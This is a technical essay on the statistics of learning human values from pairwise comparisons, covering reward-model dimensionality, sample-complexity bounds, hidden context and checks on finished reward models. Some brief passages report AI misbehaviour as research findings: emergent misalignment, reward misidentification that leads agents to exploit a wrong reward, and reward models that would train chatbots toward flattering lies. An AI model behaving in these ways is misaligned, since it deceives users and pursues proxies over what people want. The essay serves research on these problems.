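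The next step is to repeat all this with different numbers of choices per user, because scarce data can make a small K look best. Suppose the responses in each pair differ by one point on a direction, in either order, and independently of the other directions. If choices are close to 50–50, the weight estimated from n choices has an error variance of about 4/n. Including the direction improves the estimate of a person's rewards only if the weights vary between people by more than that:

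| Standard deviation of the weight between users | Effect of a typical weight on a 50–50 choice | Choices needed per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 |

With about nine choices per person in PRISM, a direction is worth including only if it would shift a typical user's choices from 50 to at least about 66 percent. Weaker directions would make predictions worse, even if the developer knew V perfectly. A penalty on large weights limits this harm but also reduces the benefit. These figures are rough for so few choices, but they show how the best K could be one or two even in a population with ten real dimensions. If the best K keeps rising as users make more choices, the amount of data is probably what limits it.

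If the best number of dimensions, K, stops rising, the prompts may be limiting it, just as the items in a questionnaire can. For example, if all the prompts are factual questions and the responses differ only in accuracy and length, two dimensions are enough to predict every user's choices, even if those users disagree strongly about religion. A developer can check for this by adding prompts on new topics, or pairs of responses that take different positions, and seeing whether the best K increases.

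Finally, the developer should report every K that predicts about equally well, along with the number of choices per user and the kinds of prompts. How well the model predicts often varies less between values of K than between random splits of the data, so repeating the analysis may change which K is best. For Reward Basis Decomposition on Community Alignment, the developer would report the whole range tested, 1 to 20.

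## How the number of dimensions affects the amount of data needed

With just nine choices per user, a reward model can learn only the strongest differences between people. More dimensions seem to require more data, and Gunnar Zarncke uses this idea in his January 2026 essay, *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, to argue that AI can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of simple channels. He calculates that if values had a thousand independent parts, learning them would take at least 20 billion examples, which would make the task hopeless.

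Zarncke argues that compression makes human values learnable, and that their inconsistency is a normal result of this compression. Many AI safety researchers instead take the inconsistency as a sign that values are hard to learn. Zarncke says he is confident in the direction of his argument but not in the numbers.

### Zarncke's calculation

The formula comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a machine can learn a task by watching an expert. In their driving simulator, for example, the features include the car's lane and its distance from the next car. The expert's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of such features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. Their theorem states that it suffices to observe

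m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Zarncke's values |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of independent demonstrations, each a full run of the task | |
| k | Number of features | 10 or 1,000 |
| γ | Discount factor: how much a reward counts if it comes one step later | 0.9 (looks about 10 steps ahead) or 0.99 (about 100 steps) |
| ε | How far the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's | 0.1 |
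| δ | Chance that the guarantee fails | 0.05 |

Zarncke's formula matches the original, and it gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| k = 1,000 | 212 million | 21 billion |

Two changes account for the difference between 1.2 million and 21 billion. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number by about 177. The k in front of the logarithm contributes a factor of 100, and the k inside it contributes 1.77. The longer horizon, which is unrelated to the complexity of values, multiplies the number by another 100. Zarncke attributes only the factor of 177, which he rounds to 200, to the bottleneck.

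### Why the formula does not show that complex values are unlearnable

The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail, and in practice far fewer can work. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With Zarncke's ε and δ, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this case, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few.

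Later methods narrow the gap by tracking which rewards are still plausible given what the expert has done. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) used a grid of 25 squares with four features. Five or six demonstrations, each a single correct move, were enough to establish with high confidence that the learner would perform almost as well as the expert. On a set of grid tasks, the Abbeel–Ng formula required 1,624,056 demonstrations to get within 0.1 of the expert's performance. In a similar test with eight features, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) obtained a performance guarantee from one demonstration. An older formula of the same type as Abbeel–Ng would need 23,146 demonstrations to give an equally strong guarantee.

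These results show that the formula can overestimate the data needed by a factor of more than 100,000. They don't show that a handful of examples could teach a machine a thousand human values, because the experiments used tiny worlds with known features and mostly simulated experts. When 11 people gave the demonstrations instead of a simulated expert, Trinh and colleagues needed over 60 percent fewer, even though some of the people's moves were mistakes. They suspect that people chose more informative examples.

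The factor of 177 is also partly a product of the proof. Abbeel and Ng's method estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates. Their proof limits the combined error across all features, so each feature's error must shrink as features are added, which puts the k in front of the formula. But they assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. Keeping each error small is therefore enough, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this to prove a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm. With that bound, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 1.8 instead of 177. Syed and Schapire believe the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

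The factor of 100 from the horizon depends on what counts as a small error. Zarncke describes ε = 0.1 as a 10 percent tolerance, but ε is in units of total reward. With at most one point per step, that total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points for γ = 0.9 and 100 points for γ = 0.99. His tolerance is therefore 1 percent of the maximum in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second. If we allow 10 percent of the maximum in both cases, ε(1 − γ) is always 0.1 and the horizon drops out:

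| | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| k = 1,000 | 2.1 million | 19,000 |

For the same thousand features, a looser tolerance and a better proof reduce the requirement from 21 billion to 19,000. The true requirement could be higher if good and bad behaviour differ by only a small part of the maximum, because the learner would then need a smaller ε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) similarly concludes that, for learners that copy an expert directly, the amount of data need not grow with the horizon if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of behaviours the learner considers is not too complex.

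In other proofs, the amount of data does grow in proportion to k. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives a method that works with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate reward models. If each of k weights can take ten values, there are 10ᵏ candidates, and the natural logarithm of that is about 2.3k. The number of examples for a thousand weights is then 100 times the number for ten. Again, this many examples are enough, but fewer might also work.

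Zarncke is probably right that fewer dimensions make learning easier. Abbeel and Ng's learner needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which of the 64 features affected the reward. But if values pass through ten channels that nobody has identified, a learner must also find those channels, which makes its problem harder than learning from ten known features. Zarncke accepts that mapping the bottleneck could still be a fatal difficulty.

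k counts the features of one expert's reward, which is different from the number that questionnaires measure. It is closer to the item dimensions than to the between-person dimensions, so finding that people differ in only two ways would not make k equal to two. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm learns the expert's values. Abbeel and Ng point out that it may never recover the true reward, since it only has to match the expert's performance on the task.

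### Whether a "goodness" direction makes values simple

All these calculations assume that the learner starts with no information about the weights. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and the comments on Zarncke's essay include a dispute about what that implies.

One commenter cited emergent misalignment as evidence that values are low-dimensional. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write bad code may also give false medical advice and support Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activations often control this behaviour, so the commenter inferred that the model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

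The reader who made the comparison to elephants replied that a direction only points to a concept the model already has, so the number of directions is weak evidence of how many examples a mind would need to learn what goodness is.

The first commenter accepted that the content lies in the weights that the direction activates, but argued that this content can't be very large, because some of these models have 8 billion parameters, which fit into 8 gigabytes, and also store a lot of other knowledge. This is a weak limit, because 8 gigabytes can hold several thousand books. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten principal components would explain most of the variation in how good people consider different actions, but gave no data.

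Another objection to the genetic argument is that people learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. Even if the brain's innate reward system is simple, the values people end up with can be much more complex than that system. If they are, the genetic argument doesn't show that adult values have few dimensions.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Learning a good concept of goodness took an enormous amount of text, but a model that has the concept may need only a few examples to start acting on it. This supports the first commenter's hope that good behaviour could generalise as widely as bad behaviour does. However, if the model's concept is wrong in some areas, moving the model along the same direction won't correct the mistakes.

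*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) gives some evidence of how much a pretrained model knows about individuals. Researchers asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to pick the statements that matched a person's survey answers. It was right 54.8 percent of the time with no examples from that person, which was better than chance, and 63.5 percent of the time with 200. Prior knowledge evidently replaces some data about what people have in common, but it replaced much less of the data about the individual, since more than a third of the predictions were still wrong after 200 examples.

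### How many comparisons low-rank preferences need

For preferences that differ between people, there is a result that gives both a sufficient and a necessary amount of data. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, consider a table of scores with one row per user and one column per item. The table has rank r, and the analyst sees only pairwise comparisons. They prove that, up to constants, each user must make at least

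r × (1 + number of items ÷ number of users)

comparisons, and that this number times the squared logarithm of users plus items is enough. With 10,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 10, the first number is 11 and the second is about 950. Ten times the rank requires ten times as many comparisons.

This supports Zarncke's general claim better than the formula he used, because it includes a lower limit. It rests on several assumptions:

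- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The scores are bounded.
- No combination of user and item comes up much more often than the others.

The lower limit also applies to the hardest preferences of this kind, so easier ones may need less data. The analyst knows only how people chose between the items. A reward model also takes the text of the responses as input, so it may need fewer comparisons.

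According to this result, the gap between the learner's error and the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is now the total number of comparisons. Halving the gap therefore always takes four times as many comparisons, but the result does not predict a point at which more data stops helping.

Under other assumptions, predictions can improve quickly and then level off. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) assumes that each user's favourite response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The learner then only has to identify the favourite, and its expected loss falls exponentially as the data grow. In a simulation with ten users and ten latent dimensions, mistakes became rare after the early part of a 400,000-round run. Predictions can level off in this way because the choices are easy, regardless of the number of dimensions.

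Kang also argues that such fast learning requires a diverse population, in which users' weights cover every direction that can change the best response. However, the paper's theorem for comparisons collected in advance doesn't assume this diversity, so it's unclear how much diversity matters for that kind of data.

### Looking for an elbow

Zarncke proposes testing whether values have few dimensions by asking people to make more and more pairwise comparisons and checking how well a model predicts their other answers. If values have k dimensions, he expects the predictions to improve more slowly after somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons. For k = 10, he puts this slowdown, or elbow, at about 150 comparisons.

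Neither formula gives 150 for ten dimensions, since 10 × log 10 is about 23 and 10² is 100. Zarncke states both only up to an unknown constant, so an elbow almost anywhere could fit either formula. Even if the constant is 1, an elbow at 150 could mean about 12 dimensions under k² or about 40 under k log k.

The elbow also depends on which comparisons people make, even if their values stay the same. Suppose someone has separate weights for ten values, and each question offers one value at the expense of another. The error variance of an estimated difference between two weights is about 4/n after n choices, so 16 choices give a standard error of about 0.5. If every question contrasts honesty with kindness, predictions will improve little after about 16 choices. If the questions cover all ten values, there are nine independent differences to estimate, and the same precision takes about 144 choices.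 Reducing the standard error to 0.25 for all nine takes about 576.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, can reach the point of diminishing returns with fewer questions. But this may not work for moral questions. In simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), adaptive questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, when preferences were very noisy or unstable.

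Unstable answers can also create an elbow by themselves. If people depart from their usual preference 15 percent of the time, no model can predict more than 85 percent of their answers, and the curve will flatten as it approaches that limit. Researchers can estimate the limit by repeating questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated questions in which people chose between patients who need a transplant.

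No study seems to have run Zarncke's test on people's values. The closest is a simulation in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) of a system that learns each voter's moral preferences from pairwise comparisons. With 20 features, accuracy was 74.6 percent after 30 comparisons and 88.2 percent after 100. In another version, with half as many features but also fewer alternatives to choose from, accuracy rose from 88.8 to 93.5 percent. This fits the idea that more features require more data. But the researchers set the number of features themselves, so the simulation can't show how many dimensions real people's values have.

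A better version of the test would give the same people four sets of pairwise questions:

| | One topic | Many topics |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Which matters more at work, honesty or loyalty? | The same kind of question about work, family, religion, politics and so on |
| Specific | Should you report a friend who pads an expense claim? | Specific cases from all of those topics |

Each set needs well over 150 questions to show whether predictions level off near 150 questions. With 250 per set, each person would make 1,000 choices. At ten seconds each, these would take nearly three hours and need several sessions. The questions should come in random order, with some repeated a week or more later. The sets should contain similar shares of close calls, or predictions will level off sooner for the easier sets.

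*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a study with part of this design. American participants rated Schwartz's 40 portraits and then decided what to do in 120 specific scenarios, balanced across his ten values. The answer format therefore changed along with the level of abstraction, whereas the proposed test would use pairwise choices throughout.

For each set, the analyst would fit a model to a person's first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 choices and predict the same held-out answers each time. The analyst would then measure the gap between the model's accuracy and the limit estimated from the repeated questions. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of choices, it forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. In that case, an elbow that appears only on a plot with ordinary axes would not indicate the number of dimensions.

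If people have a small, fixed number of value dimensions, the two sets with many topics should level off after about the same number of choices, and adding more topics shouldn't change that number. If each new topic delays the levelling off, or if specific questions level off much later than abstract ones, that number depends on the questions. The analyst should also use the abstract answers to predict the specific ones, because the abstract and specific sets could both level off at 150 choices and still measure different dimensions. The predictions would then be poor.

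## Checking what a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still be wrong about what they value. This can happen when the responses people compare never separate two values, or when people disagree but the developer fits a single score to everyone's choices.

### When the comparisons never separate two values

Suppose a reward model scores responses by

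reward = honesty weight × honesty + kindness weight × kindness,

and in every training pair, the more honest response is also kinder by the same amount. If that amount is d, the rewards differ by (honesty weight + kindness weight) × d. The choices therefore identify the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. The table shows the chance of choosing the more honest response under three sets of weights.

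| Honesty and kindness weights | Training pair: more honest by 1, kinder by 1 | New pair: more honest by 1, less kind by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 and 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 50% |

All three fit the training data equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them. But they make very different predictions when someone has to choose between a blunt truth and a white lie.

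Liu and colleagues give the general rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Pairwise comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that affect reward differences. A developer can look for the other directions in the table

M = average of zzᵀ,

where z lists the feature differences between the two responses in a pair. In the example, every z is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so M has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The zero belongs to the contrast between honesty and kindness, which the data say nothing about. If one pair in ten set the two values against each other, the eigenvalues would be 1.8 and 0.2. With 1,000 comparisons and choices close to 50–50, the standard error would then be about 0.07 for the sum of the weights and 0.2 for the difference between them.

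The training method determines the model's weights along any direction that the data leave open. In the example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. A penalty on large weights would instead push both towards 0.5. In either case, people's choices don't affect the prediction for the blunt truth and the white lie.

Developers use the scores to train chatbots, so if the fitted weights happen to be 0 and 1, training will favour flattering lies, which were not in the original comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in AI agents trained on learned rewards. Features that had no effect on the true reward made that reward harder to learn. Optimising a wrong reward then led the agents into situations unlike the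 training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

### Responses that are too alike

Real preference data can have this problem because the responses usually come from language models, which tend to give similar answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses selected to differ on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. People within each country varied widely in their choices. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional response, and 30 percent included one that reflected survival values, so people who prefer such responses would rarely have had the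 chance to choose one.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn a preference along these axes from training. They had GPT-4o choose between responses to prompts from PRISM, always favouring the same value, and fine-tuned other language models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the unmodified ones only about half the time, which is close to chance. The figure rose to between 70 and 90 percent when the researchers instead had a single model write four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

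GPT-4o made the choices in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the responses. It matched the researchers' own labels only 86 percent of the time on one axis and 78 percent on the other, but its errors affected both cases.

Similar responses may be one reason the earlier test with Reward Basis Decomposition found no useful personal differences in PRISM. This explanation is less likely for the same result in Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the responses in that dataset.

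### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately paired values with superficial features in their examples to see which the language models would pick up. For example, a fictional user always chooses AI tools that avoid harm and use formal language over tools that promote justice and use informal language. The model must then predict whether this user would choose a tool that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that promotes justice but uses formal language. As with honesty and kindness, the examples fit either explanation, and the test question separates them.

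The researchers used eleven values, six of them moral duties described by the philosopher Ross and five from Schwartz's list of ten. They combined these with 20 pairs of superficial features in eight areas, such as healthcare and finance. Before each question, they showed 5, 20 or 40 examples to nine older models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

On average, the models predicted that the user would follow the value in only 30 percent of cases, ranging from 23 percent for GPT-4.1-mini to 40 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of examples made almost no difference, as one would expect, because more examples of the same kind don't help to separate the two explanations. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to only 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

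The superficial feature explained the user's choices as well as the value did, so the models were not making a logical error. The results show what the models assume about people when the evidence fits both explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting choices from the value isn't always the reasonable option, and that a perfect overlap between value and feature is a worst case.

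In a separate check, the researchers told people which value the user preferred, and those people predicted the intended choice 91 percent of the time. This doesn't show what people would have inferred from the examples alone. The models learned from examples in a prompt, so a reward model trained on many thousands of choices might behave differently.

### When people disagree but the model has one score

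Even comparisons that separate every value can give misleading scores if people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

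If every pair is equally common in the data, fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total wins. Responses with more wins therefore get higher scores, and B comes first. The fitted model gives A a 42 percent chance of beating B, although 60 percent of people prefer A. Without C, A would score higher than B, so including a response that nobody ranks first can change the order of the other two.

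Even with the same people and responses, the mix of pairs can also change which response scores highest. If the data contain more than twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, A scores highest even with C included.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing. When there is hidden context and all pairs are equally common, a reward model that gives each response a single score ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another response. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their rank on each ballot.

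As with other voting rules, people can gain from misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who prefer A falsely ranked B last, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win.

B may still be the right winner, because the choices don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority would rate A at 10 and B at 9, while the minority would rate A at 0 and B at 10. B then has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. But if the majority would rate A at 10 and B at 1, and the minority would rate A at 8 and B at 10, A has the higher average, 9.2 against 4.6. If people always choose the response they like better, both cases produce the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such data, however many comparisons it uses.

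The paper's main example is an AI assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's choices gives this information a low score. Yet leaving it out helps the majority only slightly and could seriously harm the students who need it.

### What the fitted score recovers

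*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what the fitted scores mean when choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The model fits exactly if each response can be assigned a positive strength so that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their strengths. If no such strengths exist, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so additional comparisons between A and B could change the winner.

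More data can't remove the mismatch between a Bradley–Terry model and choices that don't follow it. In a test with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't, even though the scores came just as close to the best a Bradley–Terry model could achieve.

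They also prove that the model fits if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are generated independently of each other. The responses may not be independent if, for example, someone produces the chosen one by editing the rejected one.

### Signs of more than one ordering

Pooled choices can sometimes show that one ordering isn't enough, even if nobody recorded who made them. If all choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise, they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example with three responses, A beats B 60 percent of the time and B always beats C, so A should always beat C. A beats C only 60 percent of the time, which rules out a single set of scores with independent noise, even though the majorities don't form a cycle. A cycle,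 in which C usually beats A, is a more extreme violation.

People can disagree even when there are no violations. If half of them rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone had tossed a coin. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such violations in the choices of seven language models. The models repeatedly compared pairs from lists of 50 items and chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice in a dilemma from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and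 the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three items and compared the result with data simulated from a single ordering. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than noise could explain. This remained true when they kept the wording of the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

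They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture selects one of up to five orderings at random, each with its own probability, and makes the choice using that ordering's scores. Each ordering also has some chance of producing a coin toss instead. The researchers summarised the result as an effective number of orderings,

exp(−sum of π log π),

where π is the probability of each ordering. This is 1 if a single ordering accounts for everything and 5 if five are equally likely.

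For human choices in the Moral Machine, the effective number was about 2.6, from three orderings:

| Share of comparisons | Whom the ordering tends to protect |
|---|---|
| 59% | Children and pregnant women |
| 26% | Law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives |
| 15% | No clear description |

These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people, so the 26 percent could come from a minority who always protect high-status people or from many people who sometimes do.

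On the same dilemmas, the language models' effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest estimates are the least certain, because they are close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed and the method was less accurate with five orderings in simulations. It recovered up to four well, but with five it found the most common ordering and estimated the rarer ones poorly. It was also less accurate when the orderings were similar.

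The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs of items at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the half-lives. This suggests the additional orderings capture something real, though not necessarily values. For example, it took about three orderings to describe how DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations. Two ranked Denver third and the most common one ranked it 41st, while its true rank is 19th, so the model seems to have had inconsistent information about Denver.

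Violations also don't always mean several orderings. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine, but fitting a mixture to its choices recovered only one ordering, so something else must have caused at least some of the violations. One possibility is noise that affects several items together, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge their method can't distinguish from a mixture. Another is that Gemma compares different features depending on the pair, such as age in one and profession in another.

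The number of orderings is also different from the number of dimensions. The four colleagues at the lunch table ordered the dishes in four different ways, although they differed only in their taste for spice. With more colleagues and more dishes, differences in that one taste could produce dozens of orderings. Three lists of scores can differ from one another in at most two independent ways, so the three Moral Machine orderings involve at most two between-person dimensions and possibly only one.

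### Checks on a finished reward model

The most direct check is to collect comparisons in which values conflict. To test honesty and kindness, a developer could write four answers to the same prompt, one honest and kind, one honest but harsh, one kind but false, and one neither honest nor kind. People then choose between the answers in every possible pair. If the reward model predicts ordinary choices well but mispredicts choices between the honest, harsh answer and the kind, false one, it has not learned how people trade off the two values. The developer should also vary length and formality independently of the values, since a reward model could rely on those features instead.

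Testing a reward model on held-out topics shows whether its scores carry over to subjects absent from the training comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to chatbots. They also measured connectivity, which is low if some differences between the test responses rarely appear in the training pairs. For a linear reward model, connectivity corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like M, adjusted for the test data.

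| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, which focus on safety, gave the lowest accuracy. But connectivity doesn't predict the full accuracy ranking, and four datasets are too few to separate its effect from other differences between them. In addition, the correct answers for the test came from a reward model rather than from people. Connectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about gaps in the training data than as a substitute for testing on new topics.

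A developer can also test the same issue at two levels of abstraction. One prompt might ask whether honesty matters more than sparing someone's feelings, with a response arguing for each side. Another might come from someone whose friend has written a bad novel and wants an opinion. If people favour honesty in both cases but the reward model does so only in the first, it may have learned to reward praise of honesty but not advice to be honest. The developer needs people's choices at both levels, because people may favour honesty in general but tact with a friend, in which case the reward model should do the same.

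Comparing reward models that fit the data equally well can show what the data don't determine. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same choices, which share a frozen language model and differ only in their final layer. They gave the same responses different scores, and adding a constant to each model's scores would not remove the differences. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on data similar to their training data. Pairs built on separately pretrained language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

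Some of these disagreements concern values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings, then used them to score one-word answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training.

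In tests with a second dataset, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained, possibly because the comparisons rarely required a choice between freedom and love, so each model kept much of the leaning it started with. But one-word answers are very abstract, and two reward models that rank "freedom" and "love" differently might still rank responses to most specific requests the same way.

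Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that start out alike can agree about something the data don't determine. In the example with honesty and kindness, every model that starts with equal weights will end with equal weights and predict 50 percent for the new pair. It is therefore better to use different language models and starting weights, and then ask people about the pairs on which the reward models disagree most.

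To detect disagreement between people, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each response a range of scores, described by an average and a variance. They then calculate

r² = variance of the average scores ÷ (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses).

An r² near 1 means the responses explain most of the variation in scores. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. One version of their method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness choices and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The measure therefore detected the mix of criteria without labels showing which one applied to each choice. But random errors also lower r², so a low r² doesn't prove that people have different values or show how many dimensions they differ on.

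### When one score is adequate

A single score is adequate for ranking responses if people largely agree about them. Factual questions with one correct answer probably come close to this, because most people prefer the correct answer. A single score can also work when people disagree, as long as the disagreement is similar for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores then rank responses by their average ratings, provided that each person's differences from the average are independent across responses and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution.

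One score is inadequate when disagreement is concentrated on certain responses, as with Pell Grants. If the 80 percent of users with high incomes prefer responses without the grant information and the 20 percent with low incomes prefer responses with it, a reward model that always favours leaving it out predicts 80 percent of choices correctly but is wrong for every low-income user. Developers should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group a decision affects.

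In the tests of Reward Basis Decomposition, a single score predicted people's choices about as well as personalised scores did. It might not match them on responses that trade one value against another in ways those users never had to judge.
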